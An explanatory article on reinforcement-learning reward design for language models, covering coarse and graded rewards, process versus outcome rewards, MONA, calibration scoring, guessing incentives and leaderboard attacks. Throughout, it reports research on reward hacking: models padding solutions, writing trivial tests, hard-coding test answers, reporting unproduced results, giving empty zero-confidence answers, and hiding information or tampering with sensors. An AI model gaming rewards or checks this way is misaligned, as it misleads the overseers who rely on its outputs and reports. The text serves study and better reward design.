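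Rounding rewards to a few levels can leave a model with little to learn from if it rarely earns more than the lowest one. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) describes a test in which a model had to sort words into categories. A reward for exact matches stayed near zero for 100,000 attempts because the model almost never produced one. A graded reward for answers with a similar meaning rose from about 0.1 to between 0.35 and 0.5. Those figures come from the graded reward, so they don't show how many answers became exactly right, but they do show that the model was learning something.

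Rounding can also hold back a model that succeeds often. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models learned to draw a box around an object in a photograph. The natural measure is the area where the model's box and the correct one overlap, divided by the total area they cover. Some models received this ratio as their reward, while others got 1 point if it exceeded 50% or 75% and 0 otherwise. When the test required a ratio of only 50%, all the models succeeded about 78% of the time. On stricter tests, the models with rounded rewards fell behind, and giving them more attempts per image did not help.

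The comparison also changed the training algorithm, which could explain part of the gap. But the models with rounded rewards got worse only on tests stricter than their own threshold, as one would expect if the missing information was the cause. An overlap of 95% is better than one of 76%, and a model can raise the overlap only by drawing a better box, so rounding prevented no gaming here and only removed useful information.

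Few graded rewards are as safe as this. Verma trained a search agent, a model that looks up answers to questions, and rewarded it for the share of words its answer had in common with the correct one. The reward stayed at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

### Breaking ties can bring the problem back

KataGo's bonus for larger leads is safe because it stays small compared with the reward for winning. Under GRPO, however, a small bonus that a developer adds to break ties within groups can have as much effect as a full reward. If four attempts all fail and one gets a bonus of 0.01, training reinforces that attempt as strongly as if it alone had succeeded.

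*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports a case where this went very badly. Wang trained language models on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, where completing a task earned 10 points. Wang also rewarded the models for predicting what they would observe next, so that they had something to learn from before they could complete tasks. This added reward was worth at most 0.1 points over a whole attempt.

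The models learned to seek situations that were easy to predict. Their predictions became almost perfect, and their success rate fell to about zero. Wang then cut the bonus's weight to a tenth of its original value, but the success rate still ended at 1% or less, because the division cancelled the reduction whenever all the attempts in a group failed. Removing only the division restored performance to the level of models trained without the bonus.

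Another way to deal with ties is to skip them. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards tied groups and draws new prompts until it has enough groups whose scores differ. This takes extra computing time, because the model has already written the discarded responses, and it doesn't help with prompts that the model never solves. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) warns that it can also fail when the reward includes a small bonus. If every attempt in a group fails but the bonuses differ, a program that looks for ties in the combined score may miss the group. The program should check for ties in the success measure alone.

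### How coarse the reward should be

The size of the score's errors explains part of the difference between these results. Rounding helped when many of the differences it removed came from the reward model's biases, as with the hedging words, and did harm when the differences were real, as with the boxes. A developer can therefore aim for levels about as wide as the score's typical error, as the clustering algorithm is designed to do.

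The binary factuality reward discarded some real differences, since a response with one error is better than a response with ten. This loss was tolerable because the policy already produced some answers without contradictions, or could do so by leaving out doubtful claims, so enough groups contained both successes and failures. Verma similarly recommends binary rewards for tasks with a clear pass or fail that the model already passes some of the time. If the model always fails, it first needs partial credit, easier prompts or examples to imitate.

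The best choice can also change during training. Early on, responses to the same prompt often differ a great deal in quality, so even a rough score can move training in the right direction. Later, most of them may be good, and the remaining differences in score are more likely to be errors. Verma recommends separately recording how many groups of responses fail completely and how many succeed completely. If most groups fail, the reward is probably too coarse or the prompts are too hard. If most succeed, harder prompts are a better way to break the ties than a finer score, which could reward meaningless differences.

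## Rewarding only the final result, or only the steps

When a model never finishes a task, it can earn partial credit only for the steps it took. A process reward scores each step, such as a line of a calculation or a web search. An outcome reward scores only the final result, which makes it a form of coarsening, because every route to the same result earns the same reward.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps, and counted mistakes in the answer separately from mistakes in the reasoning. Feedback on outcomes produced right answers with few labels. Feedback on the steps, or something close to it, helped when the reasoning also had to be right. Uesato and colleagues advise rewarding outcomes when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and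 steps otherwise, for example in education, where the reasoning may matter as much as the answer.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) strengthened the case for rewarding steps. The researchers trained a reward model on human labels for the individual steps of model-written solutions to competition maths problems. When it chose from a large pool of solutions to each problem, it chose correctly 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a reward model trained on final answers. But the reward model only scored existing solutions. If its scores become the training reward, the policy can learn what raises them.

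### Why longer solutions earned more

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on maths problems with PPO. A correct final answer earned 5 points. In some runs, a process reward model also scored each step between 0 and 1, and the policy earned the sum of these scores.

Suppose every plausible step scores 0.9. A solution with 5 steps then gets 4.5 points for its steps, and one with 20 steps gets 18. Adding 5 points for a correct answer brings the short solution to 9.5, so a long wrong solution can score almost twice as much as a short correct one. The extra steps don't have to be false, because the policy can repeat a true one.

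In one example, the trained model answered a question about the tenth term of a sequence, and its early steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98. It then added steps that consisted of a single word or an emoji. Some of these scored only 0.12 or 0.20, but every positive score added to the total, which reached 146.

The labels used to train the process reward model may have contributed to this. To label a step, the researchers had another model complete the solution eight times from that point, and they counted the step as correct if any of the eight reached the right answer. The label measures whether the solution can still succeed. Repeating a line rarely prevents success, so a step can be labeled correct without making any progress.

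Two obvious remedies can still reward padding. Averaging the step scores rewards adding easy steps. If three steps score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the average is 0.7, and repeating the best step three more times raises it to 0.8. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each step fails when an added step scores more than the penalty. Gao and colleagues tested both remedies on artificially padded solutions and found that both could still score repetitive solutions above the original.

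### Keeping the total within bounds

Their first remedy is to clip the step rewards at zero. If s is a step's score and η is a chosen threshold,

reward = min(s − η, 0).

With η = 0.8, a step that scores 0.9 earns 0 and one that scores 0.6 earns −0.2. Five good steps and twenty good steps both earn 0, which is the most any solution can earn for its steps. The rule ignores differences between good steps but still penalizes bad ones. It also creates an incentive to leave out steps that might score badly, including some that the solution needs.

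Their other remedy, called Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The last step gets no step reward, because the reward for the final answer already covers it, and the second-to-last step keeps its full score. Here is a solution with five steps.

| Step | Score | Reward | Total from this step onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15 | 0.80 |
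| 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5 (last) | not used | 0 | 0 |

The total for a solution with K steps is

(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + … + (s₍K−2₎ − s₍K−1₎) + s₍K−1₎ = s₁.

Every score after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The total equals the score of the first step, which cannot exceed 1, however long the solution is.

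PPO reinforces a step according to the total reward from that step onward. Under Delta, this total is the step's own score plus the reward for the final answer, as the last column shows, so later padding does not increase it.

Delta alone may still encourage the policy to put off finishing. When it could write the last step, finishing brings no further step reward, whereas another plausible step has a positive score. Clipping the scores before taking the differences removes this incentive because no score is then above zero.

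The table shows the accuracy of one model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on the MATH benchmark, both when it always chose the most probable next word and when it drew words at random according to their probabilities.

| Training reward | Most probable words | Random draws |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Correct answer + raw step scores, after one epoch | 11.2% | 14.7% |
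| Correct answer + clipped step scores | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Correct answer + Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Correct answer + clipping and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Clipping and Delta both prevented the collapse, but step scores then added little beyond rewarding correct answers alone. Across six models, the combined method raised accuracy on randomly sampled answers by 0.4 to 1.8 points over the outcome reward. When the models always chose the most probable next word, the gains were smaller, and one model did slightly worse. Gao and colleagues also tried adding a learned model's estimate of whether the answer was correct, but this made no difference, probably because a program was already checking the answers.

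### Why DeepSeek rewarded only results

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used such programs to train its reasoning models. For a maths problem, the model had to put its final answer in a box so that a program could compare it with the correct one. For a programming problem, a compiler ran the model's code on a set of tests. The only other reward for the first model, R1-Zero, was for marking where its reasoning began and ended.

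R1-Zero's developers used no learned reward models to score either results or steps on reasoning tasks. They had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training, and retraining the reward models to keep up would have taken more computing power and complicated the process. They also suspected that imposing human patterns of reasoning would stop the model from finding better ones. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

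This reward did not depend on whether people could follow the reasoning, and R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. For the next model, R1, the developers added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced the model's performance.

Tasks such as writing have no answer that a program can check, so the developers did use learned reward models there. They limited these rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of training, because longer use led the model to game them. Their reward for helpfulness was based only on the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning before it. Some developers also keep safety monitors' readings out of the reward so that the readings stay informative.

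### One score for sixty turns

An outcome reward gives the same credit to every step of an attempt. If a model completes a task in 60 turns and 20 of them are useless, training reinforces all 60.

Over many attempts, some of this evens out, because useful steps appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones and so gain more on average. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) cites a proof by Sullivan and Koller (2025) that, under mild assumptions, GRPO with an outcome reward already contains an implicit process reward. But a longer attempt is likely to mix more useful and useless steps, so a single score is less informative about each of them.

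Zhao and colleagues tested whether explicit step rewards help by training Qwen3.5-9B, a language model that can also process images, to edit film trailers. They built 797 tasks from 49 films and their released trailers, and kept 81 tasks from six of the films for testing. There were four types of task:

- Content Selection: pick the right shots from a pool.
- Narrative Sequencing: put shuffled shots in order.
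- Rough Cut: decide where each shot should start and end.
- Fine Cut: add dialogue, music and transitions, and produce the finished video.

In each turn, the model could inspect clips, run commands and edit files. The outcome score came from comparison with the real trailer, from an AI judge (Gemini 3.1 Pro), or from both. For the process reward, a different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated each turn three times as −1, 0 or +1, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

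They used GRPO, which compared the outcomes of eight attempts at the same task and also compared the ratings that those attempts received at the same turn. The credit for a turn was

outcome advantage + λ × process advantage,

where an advantage is a score after GRPO's usual rescaling within the group. One version had no process reward (λ = 0), and another kept λ at 0.5 for all 50 training updates. The third version kept λ at 0.5 for 20 updates and then reduced it rapidly, to 0.36 at update 21, 0.06 at update 25 and zero from update 30.

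| Task type | Before training | Outcome only | Fixed process weight | Faded process weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Narrative Sequencing | 0.303 | 0.500 | about 0.46 | 0.552 |
| Rough Cut | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Fine Cut | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| All tasks | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Attempts cut off by a limit | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |

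With the fixed weight, the model often gathered evidence until it reached a limit, such as the maximum of 100 turns, without submitting a result. It averaged 82 turns per attempt, compared with 45 for the outcome-only model, and made three times as many tool calls. After update 30, its process reward kept rising while its outcome reward fell. In Content Selection, it finished with about the same score as a model that picked every shot (0.478).

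The judge's rules may explain this, because a turn could earn +1 for finding new, relevant information, but routine file operations earned 0. Suppose that at turn 30, four of the eight attempts inspect another clip and earn +1, while the other four save their answers and earn 0. After GRPO's rescaling and the weight of 0.5, inspecting gets a bonus of about 0.47 and saving gets an equal penalty. The outcome reward favours finishing, but the process reward discourages it at every such turn.

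Fading the process reward removed this conflict, and the model kept some of the habits it had learned. The final model wrote longer reasoning than the outcome-only model and looked at more images per attempt (130 compared with 84).

The benefit was greatest on Fine Cut, the longest type of task, where outcome-only training did worst of the three methods. Fine Cut accounts for almost nine tenths of the faded version's overall lead. On the other three types of task, the faded version averaged 0.568, against 0.559 for outcome-only training.

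One possible explanation is that Fine Cut attempts contained a more even mix of good and bad turns. Zhao and colleagues had the process judge rate the untrained model's turns and calculated

mixing = 2 × min(good turns, bad turns) / (good turns + bad turns).

An attempt with 10 good turns and 30 bad ones has a mixing score of 0.5. The average score was 0.65 for Fine Cut and between 0.30 and 0.39 for the others. Giving every turn the same credit is less informative when good and bad turns are mixed like this.

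The study used a single random seed, so luck could explain some of the smaller differences. The comparison between the fixed and faded weights is better controlled than the others, because the faded run continued from the fixed run's state at update 20. The Fine Cut result depends entirely on an AI judge, since that task had no automatic comparison with the real trailer. Different models judged the outcomes and the turns, but both were Gemini models and may share some preferences.

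### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An outcome reward also reinforces faulty reasoning that happens to give the right answer. In an example from Gao and colleagues, Tom has 220 baseball cards. He wants to keep at least half and divide the rest equally among five brothers, and the task is to find the smallest number he can keep. The model calculated that each brother would get 22 cards, multiplied 22 by 5 and answered 110. That is the right number, but the model had calculated the brothers' share instead of Tom's. With 222 cards, Tom would have to keep 112 and the brothers would share 110, so the same method would give the wrong answer.

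Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, studied this with artificial word problems for which a program knew every correct step. They trained very small models, with 100 million parameters, on problems with 11 to 14 arithmetic operations and tested them on problems with 15 to 20. Some models received an outcome reward, and others received a mixture such as

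0.2 × outcome + 0.8 × share of required steps that are correct.

The strictest version paid 1 for a correct answer only if every required step was also correct, and otherwise paid 0.

Checking the steps improved the models' success rate on the harder problems by 4–5%. Models also could not raise their rewards by repeating steps. In the mixture, the share depended on the steps that the problem required, so padding could not increase it. In the strict version, the step check could only take away the reward for a correct answer.

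However, the test counted a solution as correct only if its steps were also correct, so the result shows that the models reasoned correctly more often, but not that they reached more correct answers. The strict reward is also harder to earn on problems with many steps, just as the binary factuality reward is harder to earn with a long answer. Outside artificial problems, a program rarely has a complete list of the correct steps.

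### When the result only looks right

An outcome reward can also reinforce a false result. Suppose a model is rewarded for writing a list-sorting program that passes three tests. A program that recognises the three test lists and prints stored answers would get full reward even if it could not sort any other list. Developers can use more tests and hide them, but this works only while the model cannot read or predict them.

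An AI agent can mislead an evaluator without anyone intending it. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-analysis task in which an agent reported that it had drawn a 5.5-kilometre risk zone on a map and saved the image. The code ran without an error, but the zone was missing from the map. The researchers call this a silent error. A process reward model that read only the code and its output marked the step as correct.

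General process reward models also made the opposite mistake of penalizing useful failures. An agent that opens an unfamiliar file may guess the wrong column name, get an error and then find the right one. The models often gave such steps very low scores, even in attempts that ended with the right answer.

Qiu and colleagues built DataPRM, a process reward model that can run its own code to check the agent's work. It gives 1 to a correct step, 0.5 to a mistake the agent can correct, and 0 to one from which it cannot recover. On the DABStep benchmark, several models each chose the best of 16 attempts at each task. DataPRM chose correctly 40.9% of the time, while a general process reward model with 18 times as many parameters did so 29.1% of the time. Taking the most common answer was right 38.0% of the time, so step scores were worse than no scores when the model giving them could not detect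 the important errors. However, DataPRM's checks used about three times as much text as those of GenPRM, another general model.

For training, they combined the two kinds of reward:

reward = 0.5 × outcome + 0.5 × average step score.

They also replaced the last step's score with the outcome whenever the two disagreed. Because the step scores are averaged, extra steps cannot push the reward above 1. If the outcome is either 0 or 1, a wrong result always earns less than a right one, so the step scores only rank attempts that have the same outcome. With ten steps, for example, a wrong result earns at most 0.45, even if the first nine steps are perfect, and a right result earns at least 0.55.

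A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 78.7% on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench, both data-analysis benchmarks. It did better on both than a model trained on outcomes alone. The model with step rewards kept improving after the outcome-only model stopped at about 200 training steps, by which time the outcome-only model's attempts had become less varied.

When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO magnifies small differences in step scores, as it did with the prediction bonus in the household tasks. The data-analysis results, which come from one training setup, suggest that magnifying these differences can help when the step scores reflect real progress.

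### MONA: ignoring what happens later

Under Delta, each step still gets credit for the final result. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose removing that credit too, in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). MONA judges each step without using later results, which makes it the reverse of an outcome reward.

Let r_t be the immediate reward for step t and a_t an overseer's approval of that step. The two methods reinforce the step as follows:

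ordinary reinforcement learning: r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T

MONA: r_t + a_t

The overseer approves steps that seem likely to lead to good outcomes, so the policy can still learn to plan ahead. But changing how later steps are measured does not increase a step's reward. This is meant to prevent multi-step gaming, even when the overseer would not recognise it. The method needs no more information than ordinary reinforcement learning does.

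In one experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program, which earned a reward if it passed the model's own tests. Suppose the program would pass thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial ones 95% of the time. Ordinary training gives the test-writing step credit for the later pass, so trivial tests earn more. If an overseer rates the thorough tests 0.8 and the trivial ones 0.2, thorough tests earn more under MONA, because the later pass doesn't affect the reward for writing tests.

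Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were too easy. That model earned a higher measured reward than the one trained with MONA, but its programs were less often correct. Farquhar and colleagues also tested MONA in settings where a model could hide information in its reasoning or tamper with a sensor.

MONA gives up performance when the overseer underrates a good step. Suppose a familiar approach succeeds 60% of the time and the overseer rates it 0.7, while an unusual one succeeds 90% of the time but gets 0.4 because it looks odd. An outcome reward would eventually teach the model to use the unusual approach, but MONA teaches it the familiar one. R1-Zero's developers wanted to avoid this kind of limit. If ordinary training isn't producing any gaming that takes several steps, a developer who switches to MONA gives up this performance for no benefit.

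The overseer also has to rate steps by their own understanding of where the steps will lead. If they wait to see the result before rating, or rely on a very accurate forecast of whether they will like it, the later result affects the reward again. The model can then gain reward by arranging results that look good to the overseer.

MONA does not stop gaming within a single step. In the test-writing task, a program that stores the expected answers passes its tests immediately, so MONA rewards it unless the overseer notices and disapproves. Hidden tests would help, and MONA can include their results in a step's immediate reward.

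## Right-or-wrong grading that rewards guessing

A reward for the final result usually grades answers only as right or wrong. On factual questions, a wrong answer and "I don't know" then both score zero, so coarsening the grade creates a harmful incentive to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a major reason language models still present false statements as fact.

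Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess that is right with probability p earns p points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so guessing scores higher on average whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. A random date is right about once in 365 tries, so even a random guess has a higher average score than admitting ignorance.

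Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that abstains when unsure scores 60 and makes no errors. The model that always guesses ranks higher because it scores about 64, even though it makes about 36 errors.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that answering "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing false statements.

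When the same grading supplies the training reward, it directly makes guessing more likely and abstaining less likely. Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to a hard question. Four are guesses, one of them correct, and four are "I don't know". The correct guess gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven responses get −0.38 each. The guesses therefore average +0.38, compared with −0.38 for abstaining.

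Kalai and colleagues show that a model can pick up errors before any grading, when it first learns to imitate text, even if the text is entirely true. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They use grading to explain why later training doesn't replace these errors with "I don't know". Their evidence is a simple proof and the survey of benchmarks, which show that the incentive to guess exists but not how much of the problem it causes.

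### A penalty that sets a confidence threshold

The repair is to score wrong answers below abstentions. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and "I don't know" earns 0, the average score from answering is

p − (1 − p)·c.

This is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). An evaluator who wants answers only when the model's confidence exceeds t should therefore set

c = t/(1 − t).

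For t = 0.75, the paper's formula gives a penalty of 0.75/0.25 = 3, although the paper lists it as 2. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2·3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
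| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

In the GRPO example, a penalty of 3 would put the abstentions at +0.63 and the guesses at −0.63 on average, which reverses the incentive. An evaluator who wants to avoid negative marks can get the same result by giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for "I don't know".

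Some school and university entrance exams, such as India's JEE, penalise errors, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues want AI benchmarks to do the same and to state the confidence threshold, t, in each question. If the threshold is hidden, a model that answers whenever it is at least 60% sure will do well at t = 0.5 and badly at t = 0.9, so its ranking depends on a number it wasn't given. They also want the main benchmarks to include these penalties, since a separate hallucination test does little to discourage guessing if a dozen better-known tests reward it.

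The penalty works only if the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right. A model that estimates a 90% chance but is right half the time will still answer at t = 0.75, and will lose a point per question on average. The penalty can also hinder learning. If a model abstains in every attempt at a hard question, all the attempts get the same score, so training never reinforces the correct answer it could have found.

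### Adding a score for stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, keep more information by having the model state its confidence, q, along with its answer. Let c now be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

c − (q − c)².

The second term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts. A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 if given with 90% confidence and −0.01 if given with 10% confidence.

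If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward simplifies to

p² − (q − p)².

The second part is smallest when q = p, so the model scores highest by stating its true chance of being right. Its average score is then p², which rises with p, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.09 if it states 30% and −0.40 if it claims to be certain. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero scores 0, slightly less than the honest guess averages.

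This reward therefore still lets the model guess, but rewards it for labeling its guesses accurately. Users can then decide how much confidence they require.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that each require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. To calculate the calibration error in the table, answers are grouped by stated confidence, and the gap between confidence and the share of right answers is averaged across the groups.

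| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other datasets: accuracy | Six other datasets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right or wrong, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Right or wrong, plus the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the Brier term lowered accuracy by about one point and almost eliminated the calibration error. When the researchers trained on maths problems instead, accuracy was 72.7% with the term and 72.9% without it, and the term reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. The model trained only on right-or-wrong grades output a confidence of 90–100% for almost every answer.

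Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinary model to write about its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even without this step.

The gains were uneven, though. On HotpotQA, a newer model, Qwen3-8B, only went from an error of 0.36 to 0.23. On unfamiliar datasets, the main model's stated confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points, and it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

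### Gaming the stated confidence

A model can game a calibration score by choosing questions or answers whose result it can predict perfectly, and failure is the easiest result to predict. When Damani and colleagues tested a reward with only the Brier term, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but never correct.

The reward for a right answer prevents this only if it is large enough. If it were half a point, an honest answer would earn p² − p/2 on average, which is negative whenever p is below 50%, so the model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose. With the Brier term, a full point is just enough to prevent this at every level of confidence.

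The logarithmic score, another common measure of forecasts, has no safe value. It adds ln q to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, and both penalties are unbounded. With one point for a right answer, a model that is less than about 65% sure scores higher on average by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

A small test confirmed this. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one, but it could also give an invalid answer. When trained with the logarithmic score, it soon gave the invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. When trained with the Brier term, it predicted 34% of the draws correctly, with a calibration error of 0.02. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic score did not cause this collapse, and accuracy was 59.5%. A reward that can be gamed in theory may therefore work for a while in practice,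 as with the KL penalty when errors are heavy-tailed.

Another safeguard is to keep the calibration score from affecting the answer. When a model already trained for accuracy received the Brier reward only for the part of its response about confidence, its accuracy stayed at 62.0% and its calibration error was 0.08. The separate confidence model in the table offers the same protection but requires running a second large model.

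### How often leading models guess

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully correct, including partial answers and abstentions. At the start of November 2026, the rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

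These rates are a poor measure of how much a model knows. GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2, and a model that always abstained would have a rate of zero. The firm therefore also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is the rule with a penalty of 1, so answering raises the expected score only when a model is more than 50% confident.

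The published figures can be used to compare two models under different penalties. The last column is calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers.

| Model (start of November 2026) | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | about 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 59% | 5% | 59 | 54 | about 45 |

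Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, so it wins under right-or-wrong grading. But it gave wrong answers in about 69% of the remaining cases, so it loses under either penalty. The last column may exaggerate its disadvantage, because a model told about the larger penalty might have answered fewer questions.

Models have improved since the firm introduced the test in late 2025. Only four of 40 models had a net score above zero then, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The best score is now 54, even though the firm has removed questions that had become too easy.

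At least one prominent leaderboard also penalizes guessing. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, reports that version 5.0 of the firm's overall index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on these questions and 5% to the non-hallucination rate, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate. In the earlier example, the model that knew 60 answers and abstained on the rest would earn 6 + 5 = 11 index points. The model that always guessed would earn 6.4 + 0 = 6.4, although it would rank higher under right-or-wrong grading.

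The differences between models show that a very capable model doesn't have to guess most of the time. They don't prove that grading causes guessing, because the developers' data and training methods also differ.

### Contests that pay only the winner

People respond to similar incentives in forecasting contests. Many contests score every forecast with a rule like the Brier score, under which honest forecasts score best on average, but give a prize only to the entrant with the best total. Second place wins no more than last place, so an entrant loses nothing by risking a terrible score for a better chance of coming first.

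*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) showed that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 100%. Suppose two entrants both believe that an event has a 70% chance. If both say 70%, they tie, and each has a 50% chance of the prize. If one says 100% instead, that entrant wins whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. The entrant's average Brier penalty rises from 0.21 to 0.30, but the prize doesn't depend on the average.

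The forecasts become less useful to the organiser, and the winner may be the luckiest risk-taker. However, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, find that the best forecaster can gain by hedging, or giving more moderate forecasts, rather than exaggerating, even in a contest with many events.

The simplest repair is to pay everyone according to their score. *Elicitation of probabilities using competitive scoring rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) proposes paying each forecaster by how far their score is above or below the others' average. But *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski et al., 2021) points out that a single large prize attracts more interest than many small payments. The prize can also be status. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, named its top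 2% "superforecasters" and paid for their travel to a conference.

Witkowski and colleagues keep the single prize but use lotteries to choose the winner. In a contest with n entrants, each event has its own lottery, which an entrant wins with probability

1/n + (own score − average score of the others)/n.

Each score lies between 0 and 1 and could be, for example, 1 minus the Brier penalty. The entrant who wins the most lotteries gets the prize. The chance of winning rises smoothly with the score, so an entrant gains nothing by accepting a lower average score for a chance of finishing first.

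In the example with two entrants, honesty still gives a 50% chance of winning the lottery. Exaggerating to 100% lowers the entrant's average chance to 45.5%, with a 54.5% chance if the event happens and a 24.5% chance if it doesn't.

The drawback is that a worse forecaster can win by luck. In a single lottery, a perfect forecaster would beat someone who always says 50% only 62.5% of the time. Over 100 events, the perfect forecaster would take the prize more than 99% of the time. But if the better forecaster's average score is only 0.02 higher, their chance of taking the prize after 100 events is only about 58%.

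The organiser must also commit to honouring the lottery result, because the scores may show that someone other than the winner forecast best. The guarantee of honesty over several events holds only if learning the result of one would not change an entrant's beliefs about the others, which would not be true of five questions about the same election.

### Which outcome the optimizer will choose

Before giving two outcomes the same score, an evaluator should ask which one the optimizer will then choose. If one might turn into a higher score, the optimizer will choose that one. This is why guessing is a better strategy than answering "I don't know", why a reckless forecast can score better than a careful one, and why schools with a pass mark favour pupils just below it over those far below.

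If two outcomes earn the same score, optimization will favor whichever is easier or more familiar, as with the factuality reward that gave full credit for abstaining. An evaluator who expects this to favor the worse outcome can score the two separately or penalize the worse one before merging them.

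## Leaderboards that report only clear improvements

In a machine learning competition, unlike a forecasting contest about future events, the organiser already has the answers, and every score reveals something about them. Kaggle, the most widely used platform for these competitions, gives entrants a set of test items, such as photographs to classify, but hides the correct labels. Teams submit guesses as often as the rules allow, and a public leaderboard shows each team's best score so far. If a team changes one guess and its score rises, the team knows the new guess is right.

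Kaggle therefore computes public scores on only part of the test set and uses the rest to choose the winner. This protects the choice of winner, but it doesn't keep the public leaderboard accurate. Researchers also often reuse a single benchmark for years without a second test set.

### Climbing without skill

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the task. Suppose the public score depends on 4,000 yes-or-no labels, and an entrant submits 1,000 lists of random guesses. The lists score 50% on average, but their scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points. The entrant keeps the 500 or so lists that scored above 50%, which average 50.6%, and then submits the answer that most of them give for each item.

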